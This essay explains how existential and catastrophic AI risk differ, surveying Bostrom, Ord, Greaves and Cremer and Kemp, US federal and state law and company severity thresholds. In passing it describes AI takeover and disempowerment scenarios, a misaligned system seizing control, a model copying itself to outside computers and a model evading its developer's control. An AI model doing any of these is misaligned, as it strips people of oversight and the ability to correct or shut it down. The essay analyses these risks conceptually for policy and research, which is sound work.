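# How to Tell Existential Risk from Catastrophic Risk in Advanced AI

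## What the two terms mean

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the range of good futures still open to it. Catastrophe is a wider category that covers any event whose harm exceeds a stated threshold, such as a number of deaths, a sum of money or a share of the population. AI researchers, legislators and the companies that build AI systems use both terms for the harm that advanced AI might do, and don't always distinguish between them. The difference matters because people who survive a catastrophe can build better safeguards afterwards, whereas an existential catastrophe, as Grey and Segerie point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), leaves humanity no chance to learn from the mistake.

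Two imagined outcomes show the difference between catastrophic and existential risk. In the first, a small group uses an AI system to design a pathogen, and the pandemic kills 400 million people, about one in twenty people alive. Hospitals and supply chains fail for several years, but vaccines arrive and the survivors rebuild their institutions and industry within a few decades. In the second, nobody dies, but AI systems come to run the economy, the armed forces and the government. People live comfortably but have permanently lost all say over their own and their descendants' future.

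The pandemic kills 400 million people, while humanity's loss of all say over its future kills no one. Most researchers who study existential risk would still rank the loss of say as worse, because it closes off most of humanity's future and the pandemic does not. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the loss in an existential catastrophe lies mainly in its effects across the whole of the future, and that the immediate toll is a smaller part even when it is huge.

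Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much bigger. Civilization is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last one per cent would also prevent nearly all of the history that humanity could have.

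Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics don't imply that early extinction would be enormously bad, and someone who thinks comfort is most of what makes a life good may doubt that the powerless but comfortable world has lost very much. The classification therefore depends partly on a judgement about value, which can't be settled by counting deaths or financial losses.

### Risk, hazard and outcome

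A hazard is a source of harm, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system with a badly chosen goal. An outcome is the state the world ends up in. A risk is the chance of a bad outcome, so existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

Some published work confuses existential risk with existential catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (Aird, 2020) cites a paper on pandemics in which each pandemic from a certain kind of research is assumed to have a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". That can't be literally right, since any global pandemic carries at least some small risk of extinction. The figure was presumably meant to be the chance of an existential catastrophe.

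The labels "catastrophic" and "existential" describe outcomes, and one hazard can lead to either. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) counts an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia as an existential risk because humanity might not survive it. He does not count a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. Similarly, whether AI-designed pathogens are an existential risk depends on what the pathogen does and what state the world is in afterwards.

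That state depends on more than the hazard. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) separate the hazard from vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and exposure (how, and how widely, the hazard reaches that weakness). They suggest that vulnerability and exposure may matter most in the collapse of something as complex as civilization. For example, AI-written malware that shuts down power stations would do much less damage in a country whose engineers can still run the grid by hand than in one where nobody remembers how.

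A risk also does not have to be likely, or even physically possible, to count as existential. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people have to base decisions on the best estimate available when they make them. On this usage, saying that something will probably never happen is a claim about the size of the risk and does not change whether the risk is existential.

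"Advanced AI" means general-purpose systems that can plan and act with little supervision. Someone can give such a system a goal, such as running a research project or a company's purchasing, and leave it to work out the steps. A program that only sorts job applications falls outside the term, though it can harm the applicants. Grey and Segerie divide the causes of AI risk into misuse, where people direct a system to do harm; misalignment, where a system pursues something its makers did not intend; and systemic effects, which arise as AI spreads through society, even if no single system misbehaves. Cause and severity vary independently. The pandemic is a case of misuse, while the same powerless world could come from a misaligned system that seizes control or from a long series of ordinary decisions to delegate.

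### Bostrom's grid

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom sorts risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, how badly the harm affects each member. He later renamed intensity "severity". Probability is a third dimension, which he leaves off the diagram. Scope is personal, local or global. Severity is either endurable, meaning the group can recover or find ways of coping, or terminal, meaning the harm annihilates the group or irreversibly cripples its members' chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. That gives six cells, and existential risk is the one that is both global and terminal. The table shows Bostrom's examples with four AI cases added.

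| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash. AI case: a self-driving car kills its passenger |
| Local | A recession in one country. AI case: a faulty AI system cuts power to a region for a week | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer. AI case: the pandemic that kills 400 million | Existential risk. AI case: humans permanently lose all say over their future |

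A harm can be "terminal" without being fatal. Bostrom's personal examples include permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison, and his local examples include permanent enslavement. The powerless world belongs in the bottom right cell for the same reason that a life sentence counts as terminal for the prisoner, even if conditions in the prison are decent.

Which cell an event falls in also depends on whose fate is being considered. The pandemic is terminal for each person it kills, and it might be terminal for a small isolated people too. It is endurable only for humanity as a whole, which is the group that matters for existential risk.

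"Endurable" is a misleading word for such things. Bostrom says that an endurable risk may be neither acceptable nor minor, and gives as examples a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that he still sets the bar needlessly high and relegates planetary-scale violence to a lesser category. Bostrom invites this criticism elsewhere in the paper, where he calls the worst disasters in history "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. But the objection applies mainly to how people use the grid. Saying that a disaster leaves survivors who can rebuild only describes the disaster, and whether it deserves less attention or money than an unlikely extinction is a separate argument. Mass suffering can also qualify as existential without extinction, provided it is global and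 permanent.

In 2013 Bostrom added two steps to the grid above "global": trans-generational, for harm that affects numerous generations, and pan-generational, for harm that affects all or almost all future ones. He also relabelled the levels of severity as imperceptible, endurable and crushing. Under this scheme, an existential risk is at least pan-generational and at least crushing. One of his new examples, an "ephemeral global tyranny", does not count as existential. Greaves lists a totalitarian regime in permanent control of the world among her examples of existential catastrophe, so the two cases differ in duration.

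*A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that the scope axis in the enlarged version now mixes space with time. A survivable genetic mutation that one person passes on to every later generation is small in space and unlimited in time, and the grid has no cell for it. The essay proposes splitting scope into spatial and temporal parts. This seems right for sorting AI scenarios, and it has no drawback. The pandemic and the powerless world are both global, since each affects everyone on Earth, but they differ in how long the damage lasts.

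### How the two categories overlap

A global catastrophe is one that seriously harms people or civilization worldwide, whether or not recovery is possible. Most writers treat existential catastrophes as a subset of these. In the 2002 grid, a risk must be global to count as existential. Grey and Segerie's severity scale similarly places unrecoverable catastrophes one level above recoverable ones.

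Many global catastrophes are not existential. Even civilizational collapse, a large and lasting loss of the institutions, industry and knowledge that sustain modern society, is not automatically existential. According to a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the collapse must be both worldwide and irreversible.

It is harder to say whether every existential catastrophe is also a global one. Aird, in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), argues that some are not. He uses the loose definition of a global catastrophe that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković offered in 2008, serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. As an illustration, they said that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would be too little, and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would be enough. A world can lose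 its long-term potential without any sudden spike in deaths or damage, and its inhabitants might even approve. Aird's examples, borrowed from the philosopher Toby Ord, include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and one where people deliberately replace themselves with machines that turn out to be incapable of feeling.

Slow disempowerment, in which people gradually lose meaningful influence over their future, is hard to reconcile with the view that existential catastrophes are a subset of global catastrophes. If the threshold for a global catastrophe is measured in deaths or dollars, a world where people have lost that influence never reaches it, so the loss is an existential catastrophe but not a global one. If losing all say over the future counts as serious harm in itself, the subset relation holds again, but the threshold can't be measured only in deaths and dollars.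 Either convention is workable, but someone who classifies risks without stating which one they use will eventually contradict someone who uses the other.

Greaves describes an existential catastrophe as a kind of event, but a slow loss of influence may contain nothing that anyone would call an event. Ord, writing about climate change, dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity's potential is gone, even if the visible damage comes much later. This resolves the conceptual problem, but it may not help people living through the process notice that the point has passed.

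### The six judgements and who makes them

Classifying an AI scenario takes six judgements, in this order:

1. Decide whether "existential catastrophe" covers extinction alone or any permanent and drastic loss of long-term potential.
2. Set the severity threshold, with its unit, at which harm becomes a catastrophe.
3. Judge whether people can still reliably direct, correct or shut down the AI system.
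4. Judge whether anyone can contain the system, which means limiting what it can reach and stopping the harm it has begun.
5. Judge whether humanity would survive the harm and recover from it.
6. Judge whether the loss is irreversible, with no realistic route back, since a loss can last for centuries without being permanent.

The definition and the threshold come first because two people who differ over them can agree on every fact about a scenario and still label it differently. A scenario can also be existential even if people keep control of the AI system. In the pandemic case, the system does exactly what its users ask, so nobody has lost control of it, and the label depends on whether humanity survives and whether the damage is permanent. If the survivors never managed to rebuild, the same pandemic, with 400 million dead, would be existential.

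Legislators make the first of these judgements when they define the terms. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, Congress defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. Under those definitions, the powerless world would count at most as a global catastrophe, in the same class as the pandemic, rather than an existential one.

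Evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities, usually have evidence on control and containment and very little on the rest. They can test whether a model is able to copy itself onto other computers, an ability Grey and Segerie discuss, but no test of the model can show whether civilization would recover from what the copies did. Developers have to consider the whole list when they write safety frameworks, which are documents that set out the dangers that would make a company add safeguards or hold a model back. They have to decide in advance how much harm triggers which response.

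Forecasters' estimates depend on how others have defined the terms. The U.S. Code requires a regular federal report with expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, giving likelihood and consequences separately. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) produced the assessment at RAND, a research institute, and followed Congress in using "existential" to mean human extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review from Cambridge University Press, acknowledges the broader meaning, which includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias, but covers only extinction scenarios. An estimate of "existential risk" from either source therefore excludes the world in which people survive but are powerless, so it isn't directly comparable with an estimate that uses Ord's definition.

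## Choosing a definition of existential catastrophe

Four definitions are in common use, and they differ mainly on outcomes in which people survive. The narrowest, in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, counts a risk as existential only if it could "result in human extinction". The risk of lesser worldwide disasters counts as global catastrophic risk, so an official can distinguish the two by determining only whether anyone would survive.

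The same section of the Code also has a combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which is broader than either term alone. It includes threats that could cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, even if the damage would not be worldwide. An AI-run cyberattack that could bring down one country's power grid would plausibly qualify, although it might be neither an existential risk nor a global catastrophic risk under the Code's definitions. Anyone who cites the statute should therefore say which term they mean.

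Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, say the extinction-only definition marks a natural division that everyone understands, but they find it too narrow. In their example, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would rather place it at the takeover, because from then on it was only a matter of time before something destroyed humanity.

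In 2002, Bostrom called a risk existential if a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition in his 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority covers "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

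The 2013 wording adds "premature" and "desirable", and both words matter. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and Bostrom counts a species that ends that way, after achieving much of what it could, as an existential success. "Desirable" allows for a future that is rich and technologically advanced and still a failure. He sorts the failures into four classes:

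- Human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets that far.
- Flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity but can only ever achieve a small part of what it might have done with it.
- Subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes permanently wrong.

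In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", the shortest of the broad definitions. He does not mention extinction separately because an extinct species has no potential left. Aird's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* explains that Ord's notion of potential includes even achievements for which nobody has yet invented the means.

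Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed the remaining definition in 2015, "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. They wanted a definition that allows for degrees of loss. If a regime takes over and humanity has a slight chance of escape, humanity's potential has shrunk but not disappeared, and it is unclear whether Bostrom's definition covers this case. Ord's later definition is better known but less exact.

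### What happens and what becomes likely

Greaves asks whether an event should count as an existential catastrophe because of what actually follows from it (an ex post definition) or because of what it makes likely (an ex ante definition). The ex post definition is simple, requiring that the event cause the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Its drawback is that nobody can be certain at the time that such a catastrophe has occurred. After an AI-backed takeover that looked permanent, people could say at most that it was very probably an existential catastrophe. They would still have had good reason to prevent it, since a risk requires only a chance of catastrophe.

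The ex post version also gives some strange results. Suppose you help somebody across the road. The delay slightly changes who meets whom, and so who is born, and a century later one of those people sets up a permanent tyranny. Under this definition, helping that person across the road was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this odd but possibly harmless, because walking past was just as likely to end in disaster, so nobody has a reason to discourage helpfulness.

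One way to exclude the case is to count only harm that is part of the event itself, as drownings are part of a tsunami. But this would also exclude extinction and permanent takeover, because most of their harm comes afterwards. Another way is to count only harm that was reasonably predictable. This works better, but it makes the definition depend on what was likely, and Greaves thinks it is then more natural to use expected value directly.

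Greaves reaches the same conclusion by asking what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, hardly anything could destroy it. Even under a world dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, the best future would still be possible, so humanity's potential would be untouched. Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. She rejects this too, since people fear outcomes such as permanent dictatorship precisely because they don't expect humanity to act well. She concludes that potential, sensibly understood, is just expected value.

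Ord's own comments fit her conclusion. He counts a collapse of civilization as existential even if a remote chance of recovery remains, which makes sense only if the probability of a good future matters as well as its possibility. "Potential" still has one practical advantage, because people can discuss it without pretending they can put a number on the value of the future.

### A takeover undone by luck

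An example shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 if people stay free and 0 if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly, which is the baseline Greaves uses. An AI-backed regime, the only danger in this example, then takes over the world. If the regime lasts, life will be so bad that the future is worth no more than extinction. There is a 10 per cent chance that the regime will fall and humanity will recover completely. Just after the takeover, the expected value of the future is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, a fall of 90 per cent. Forty years later, a flood wrecks the data centre the regime depends on, rebels overthrow the regime, and the expected value returns to 100.

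Under the extinction-only definition, no existential catastrophe happened. The ex post definition gives the same answer in hindsight, although anyone who applied it in the regime's first year should have put the chance of one at 90 per cent. Bostrom's definition also seems to depend on the outcome. He describes a small, miserable population living in a wrecked ecosystem among great but unused technology, and says this would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed". If potential means the best future still possible, it was 100 throughout.

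Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the flood an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden good turn at the end of a fairy tale. If the regime had permanently defeated the rebels instead, they would count two existential catastrophes. The takeover removed 90 of the original 100 units of expected value and the rebels' defeat would have removed only 10, but each would count because it removed most of the expected value left at the time.

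This verdict seems the most useful for people who have to act before they know the outcome, because the takeover was worth enormous efforts to prevent regardless of the lucky flood.

If an existential catastrophe is defined as a large loss of expected value, a near miss can count as one. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If such a war would have destroyed everything of value, which is doubtful, then at his upper figure the crisis halved the expected value of the future. Similarly, a company that switched on an AI system with a 60 per cent chance of permanently enslaving humanity would have caused an existential catastrophe at that moment, even if the system then did nothing wrong. Most people would say that the company had taken an appalling risk and avoided disaster. The expected-value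 definition makes that harder to say, because it uses the word "catastrophe" for what is ordinarily called a risk.

Greaves's preferred definition adds the condition that the event must cause "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She includes "permanent" to exclude an artificial case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and dies, after which the world returns to normal. Greaves describes the cases she cares about as ones where expected welfare falls across the whole future, and she is willing to call a lucky escape a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. "Permanent" therefore has to describe the prospect at the time of the takeover, so the forty-year regime still qualifies even though its damage turned out not to be permanent.

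### Whose probabilities count

The example assumed a 10 per cent chance of escape without saying whose estimate that was. The definition can't use personal confidence, because a bad day that made somebody much gloomier about humanity's future could then count as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a given person's evidence supports each possibility.

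She tests the definitions on a case she calls *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and people reasonably hope to overthrow it within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. Eventually the public finds out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery is just very bad news. But if an existential catastrophe is defined by how far the public's estimate of the future's value drops when it learns of an event, the discovery itself counts as one.

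Greaves's solution is to ask what an event would cause rather than what it would be evidence for, an operation philosophers call counterfactual imaging. Finding the regime's secret files does not count as an existential catastrophe, because the discovery does not make the regime more durable. The arrival of a locked-in regime makes the future worse, so it counts whether or not anyone knows about the lock-in.

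Using objective chances leads to the same verdicts more directly. The takeover immediately lowers the real chance of recovery, and the discovery doesn't lower it further. But at the level of particles, the future may already be settled, in which case every probability is 0 or 1. Useful chances have to come from a higher-level description, such as politics or psychology, and it's unclear which description to choose. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities for this reason, though she grants that others could reasonably choose differently.

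Evidential probabilities raise a separate problem for events we already know about. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, then the evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, and adding it again doesn't change the probabilities. The natural response is to judge an event by the evidence available just before it happened.

People who use the same definition of existential catastrophe can still classify a situation differently if they have different evidence. An engineer who knows that an AI model has copied itself to computers outside the company may think recovery very unlikely, while a minister who has not heard about it thinks recovery quite likely. A classification should therefore include its date and the evidence behind it.

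### How much must be lost

Greaves writes the test as an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E_X[V])$$

Here *E*[*V*] is the expected value of the future before C is taken into account, *E*<sub>C</sub>[*V*] is the expected value given that C happens, and *E*<sub>X</sub>[*V*] is the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α sets how large the loss has to be. Greaves suggests that α could be 90 per cent and that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. For the AI-backed regime, the left side is 100 − 10 = 90. With α at 50 per cent, the right side is 50, so the takeover qualifies. With α at 90 per cent, the right side is also 90, so the takeover narrowly fails to qualify.

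Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that definitions of this kind are too ambiguous for a rigorous or replicable risk assessment, because analysts have to decide for themselves how severe the destruction must be and how likely it must be to last. Greaves replies, in effect, that the concept of existential catastrophe is vague and a good definition should be vague in the same way. That is a fair answer in philosophy, but it doesn't help two analysts who have to classify the same facts the same way.

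Even careful writers are inconsistent about the threshold. Aird's piece on Venn diagrams refers to the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential, but in a comment below it he explains this as losing the possibility of anything close to the best possible future. A future that is permanently 40 per cent worse than the best one meets the definition in the comment but not the one in the text.

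Whether α is 50 or 90 per cent matters far less than the estimate of humanity's potential to which the percentage applies. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> more human lives of normal length. If humanity spreads through space and most minds run on computers, he estimates the equivalent of 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Measured against this larger estimate, a happy billion years on Earth would achieve one part in 10<sup>36</sup> of humanity's potential, so anything that permanently kept people on Earth would be an existential catastrophe. The same future would involve no loss if humanity's potential were limited to the 10<sup>16</sup> lives possible on Earth.

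### Whether the verdict depends on values

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise the standard definition for assuming a contested ethics, which they call the techno-utopian approach. They say it combines transhumanism, which values moving beyond the present human form; total utilitarianism, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives; and strong longtermism, under which effects on the far future often decide what to do now. They point out that, under Bostrom's definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress. They doubt that many people would accept this. In a survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians and many others.

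They think that more abstract definitions hide the problem. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. But people need some idea of that potential before they can tell what threatens it. Someone who thinks humanity's future lies in overcoming its biology will see a danger in slower technological progress, while others will see it in faster progress. The values in Bostrom's wording are at least visible, so a reader can reject them.

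Bostrom accepts part of this. He says extinction and permanent stagnation are defined in descriptive terms, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, since one might prevent a worse one.

Bostrom does argue that people need not be utilitarians to care about existential catastrophes. The philosopher Robert Adams, for instance, sees the future of humanity as a shared project that people owe some loyalty to, and an existential catastrophe would end or severely restrict that project. Bostrom adds that people who are unsure what is valuable have a reason to keep their options open until they know more. This partly answers the complaint about the Long Reflection, because people don't need to know which future is best to see that an asteroid could remove most of the good ones. Cremer and Kemp accept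 that this argument may work for asteroids, but they expect much less agreement about outcomes other than extinction.

The criticism is a strong objection to counting technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe. It is a weak objection to counting a brutal, permanent world dictatorship, because someone with no interest in space settlement or digital minds can still think that such a dictatorship destroys most of what matters. Permanent but comfortable rule by AI is an intermediate case, because people disagree about how much self-government is worth.

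Cremer and Kemp recommend separating four kinds of work: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different forms of society, the study of catastrophic risks, and the study of extinction risks. This would prevent some mistakes. For example, journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. But the separation leaves a gap for AI, because a permanent loss of power without deaths might count as neither a catastrophic risk nor an extinction risk.

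Greaves describes replacing a value-laden definition with a plain description of the cases that matter most, which could fill the gap. For example, an analyst could estimate the chance that AI systems will govern people who cannot, and never will be able to, change or remove them. Readers could then decide how bad that would be.

### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life because he sees no reason to define what is valuable by the boundaries of a biological species. If people changed themselves so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe. He even suggests that permanently ruling out any such change might itself be a catastrophe.

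An AI system that killed everyone and carried on by itself would arguably count as "Earth-originating intelligent life," so a literal reader of Bostrom's definition could say that no extinction had occurred. Bostrom clearly did not intend this. His 2002 paper lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the causes of sudden extinction, giving the example of a system that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator. In 2013 he discusses machines without consciousness replacing biological intelligence, which he treats as a flawed realization because there may be great wealth but nobody to enjoy it.

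Greaves therefore adds the word "sentient" to the extinction definition, making it "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Machines that feel nothing would not count as a continuation of such life, but machines that can feel might. She says that if machines that can feel replaced humans as the dominant species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even a takeover by unfeeling machines might not be an existential catastrophe, she adds, if they went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

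Many people will find this hard to accept, since the machines' later happiness doesn't benefit the people they replaced. Cremer and Kemp would limit the study of existential risk to *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask living people what future they want. Congress used the phrase "human extinction" in the statute without defining either word. On an ordinary reading, humans would be extinct even if they had digital successors. If all of humanity willingly became digital minds, that would therefore be an existential catastrophe under the statute, though Bostrom might consider it a success.

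### Four definitions applied to one scenario

Suppose that AI systems govern ten billion people, who live long, healthy and prosperous lives. Nobody died in the change of power, but no human can alter or remove the systems, and there is no realistic way to return to human government.

| Definition | Is it an existential catastrophe? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (U.S. Code) | No | People are alive. It is a global catastrophe at most, if losing self-government counts as significant harm to civilization |
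| Extinction, or permanent and drastic destruction of potential for desirable development (Bostrom, 2013) | Probably | Whether AI rule keeps humanity far below what it could have achieved |
| Destruction of long-term potential (Ord, 2020) | Yes, if most good futures require self-government | Which futures the AI systems leave open |
| Loss of a large fraction of expected value (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) | It depends on the numbers | How good life under AI rule is, compared with humanity's prospects just before it |

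Under the expected-value definition, whether an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe depends partly on humanity's prospects beforehand. Suppose the future under AI rule is worth 60 and a free and flourishing future is worth 100. If humanity was previously certain of the free future, the takeover reduced expected value by 40 per cent, which is below even the lower of Greaves's two thresholds. If humanity had faced an even chance of extinction or the free future, the takeover raised expected value from 50 to 60. Bostrom could still class the outcome as a failure because, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe, his definition compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach. Someone who thinks that self-government is most of what makes a future good would reject the value of 60 and might choose 5 instead, which would make the takeover existential in both cases.

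### Which definition suits which purpose

For legislation, the extinction-only definition is the best starting point because an agency can apply it without first deciding what humanity's future should contain. Legislators who want to treat permanent AI rule differently from a pandemic from which humanity fully recovers should add a category defined in descriptive terms, such as a permanent loss of people's ability to direct or shut down the AI systems that govern them. Writing "potential" or "expected value" into a statute would leave officials and judges to settle unresolved philosophical disputes.

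Forecasters should ask about extinction separately from other existential outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer a broader definition, but they advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction. For outcomes that leave survivors, forecasters need a condition that somebody could check on a given date, such as whether any government can still shut down the systems it depends on. Nobody can check on a given date whether the condition is permanent, so forecasters should separately estimate the chance that it would last forever.

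The expected-value definition suits ethics best, since it can handle outcomes that leave some chance of recovery. Anyone who uses it should state the values, evidence and threshold they assume, because each of these can change whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2013 wording is good enough for sorting AI scenarios without putting numbers on them, provided "permanent" means there was no realistic chance of recovery on the evidence available at the time.

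## Setting the severity threshold for a catastrophe

Writers and legislators don't agree on how large a catastrophe has to be. Under California's law on advanced AI, an incident that kills or seriously injures 51 people can be large enough. Bostrom and Ćirković thought even 10,000 deaths would be too few for a global catastrophe. Each threshold suits its purpose, but "catastrophic risk" means something different in a company's legal filing than in a paper on human extinction.

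### Thresholds from fifty people to a billion

The lowest thresholds come from American states. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property losses (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

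New York and Illinois have since adopted the same threshold. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the state's governor signed in July 2026, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

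Legislators have also considered a threshold of 100 people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised an earlier version of SB 53 that set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Illinois's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would limit developers' liability for "critical harm", which starts at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

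Some AI companies have set higher thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar figures to illustrate a catastrophe. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described the abilities that could lead to severe harm but didn't set a death toll. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone who relies on one should give its date.

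Writers on global risk set the threshold much higher, and Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses is one of the lower ones. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation used the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, or a comparable impact. Other thresholds in use are several million deaths and one billion deaths.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Casualties as a multiple of 50 |
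|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | 1 |
| 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Separate Illinois bill on liability | 2 |
| Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI (2025); Anthropic (2023) gave similar figures, counting deaths only | At least 20 |
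| Several million deaths | Some writing on global risk | Tens of thousands |
| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage | Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | 200,000 |
| A tenth of humanity, about 820 million people | Global Challenges Foundation (2016) | 16.4 million |
| One billion deaths | Some writing on global risk | 20 million |

The last column slightly understates the gap, because the state laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, while the global thresholds count only deaths. The monetary thresholds are closer together. Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion is 10,000 times SB 53's $1 billion, while the ratio for casualties is 200,000. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property and hurt nobody would be five times SB 53's threshold, but only half the $10 billion that Bostrom and Ćirković considered too small for a global catastrophe.

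The choice among global thresholds can also change whether an event counts as a catastrophe. The imagined pandemic that kills 400 million people is a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard, but it falls below the thresholds of a tenth of humanity and a billion deaths. It might still qualify under the 2016 report's definition because of its effect on hospitals and supply chains. Congress put no number in the federal definition of global catastrophic risk, so officials have to decide how much harm is "significant".

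### SB 53 clause by clause

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence, and each part of it narrows or widens the category.

The sentence begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", so it covers harm that has not yet happened but excludes remote possibilities. By contrast, the usual meaning of existential risk includes even a very unlikely extinction.

The risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, including one the developer has never released. Storage alone could create the risk if thieves could steal a model from the developer's servers and use it to make a weapon.

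The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, so it need not be the only cause. A terrorist who follows a model's instructions is responsible for the attack, but the model has also contributed to it.

Under the act, the harm can be death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, shortens this to "more than 50 deaths". That wording would exclude a chemical attack that blinded a thousand people but killed nobody, which the act covers.

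The alternative is more than $1 billion in damage to tangible or intangible property. The committee notes that a fall in share value does not count. Without that exception, bad news about an AI product could meet the threshold by lowering a company's market value by more than $1 billion. The Assembly version of the RAISE Act amendment, published by the New York State Legislature, contains the same exception.

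Finally, the harm must arise from an incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

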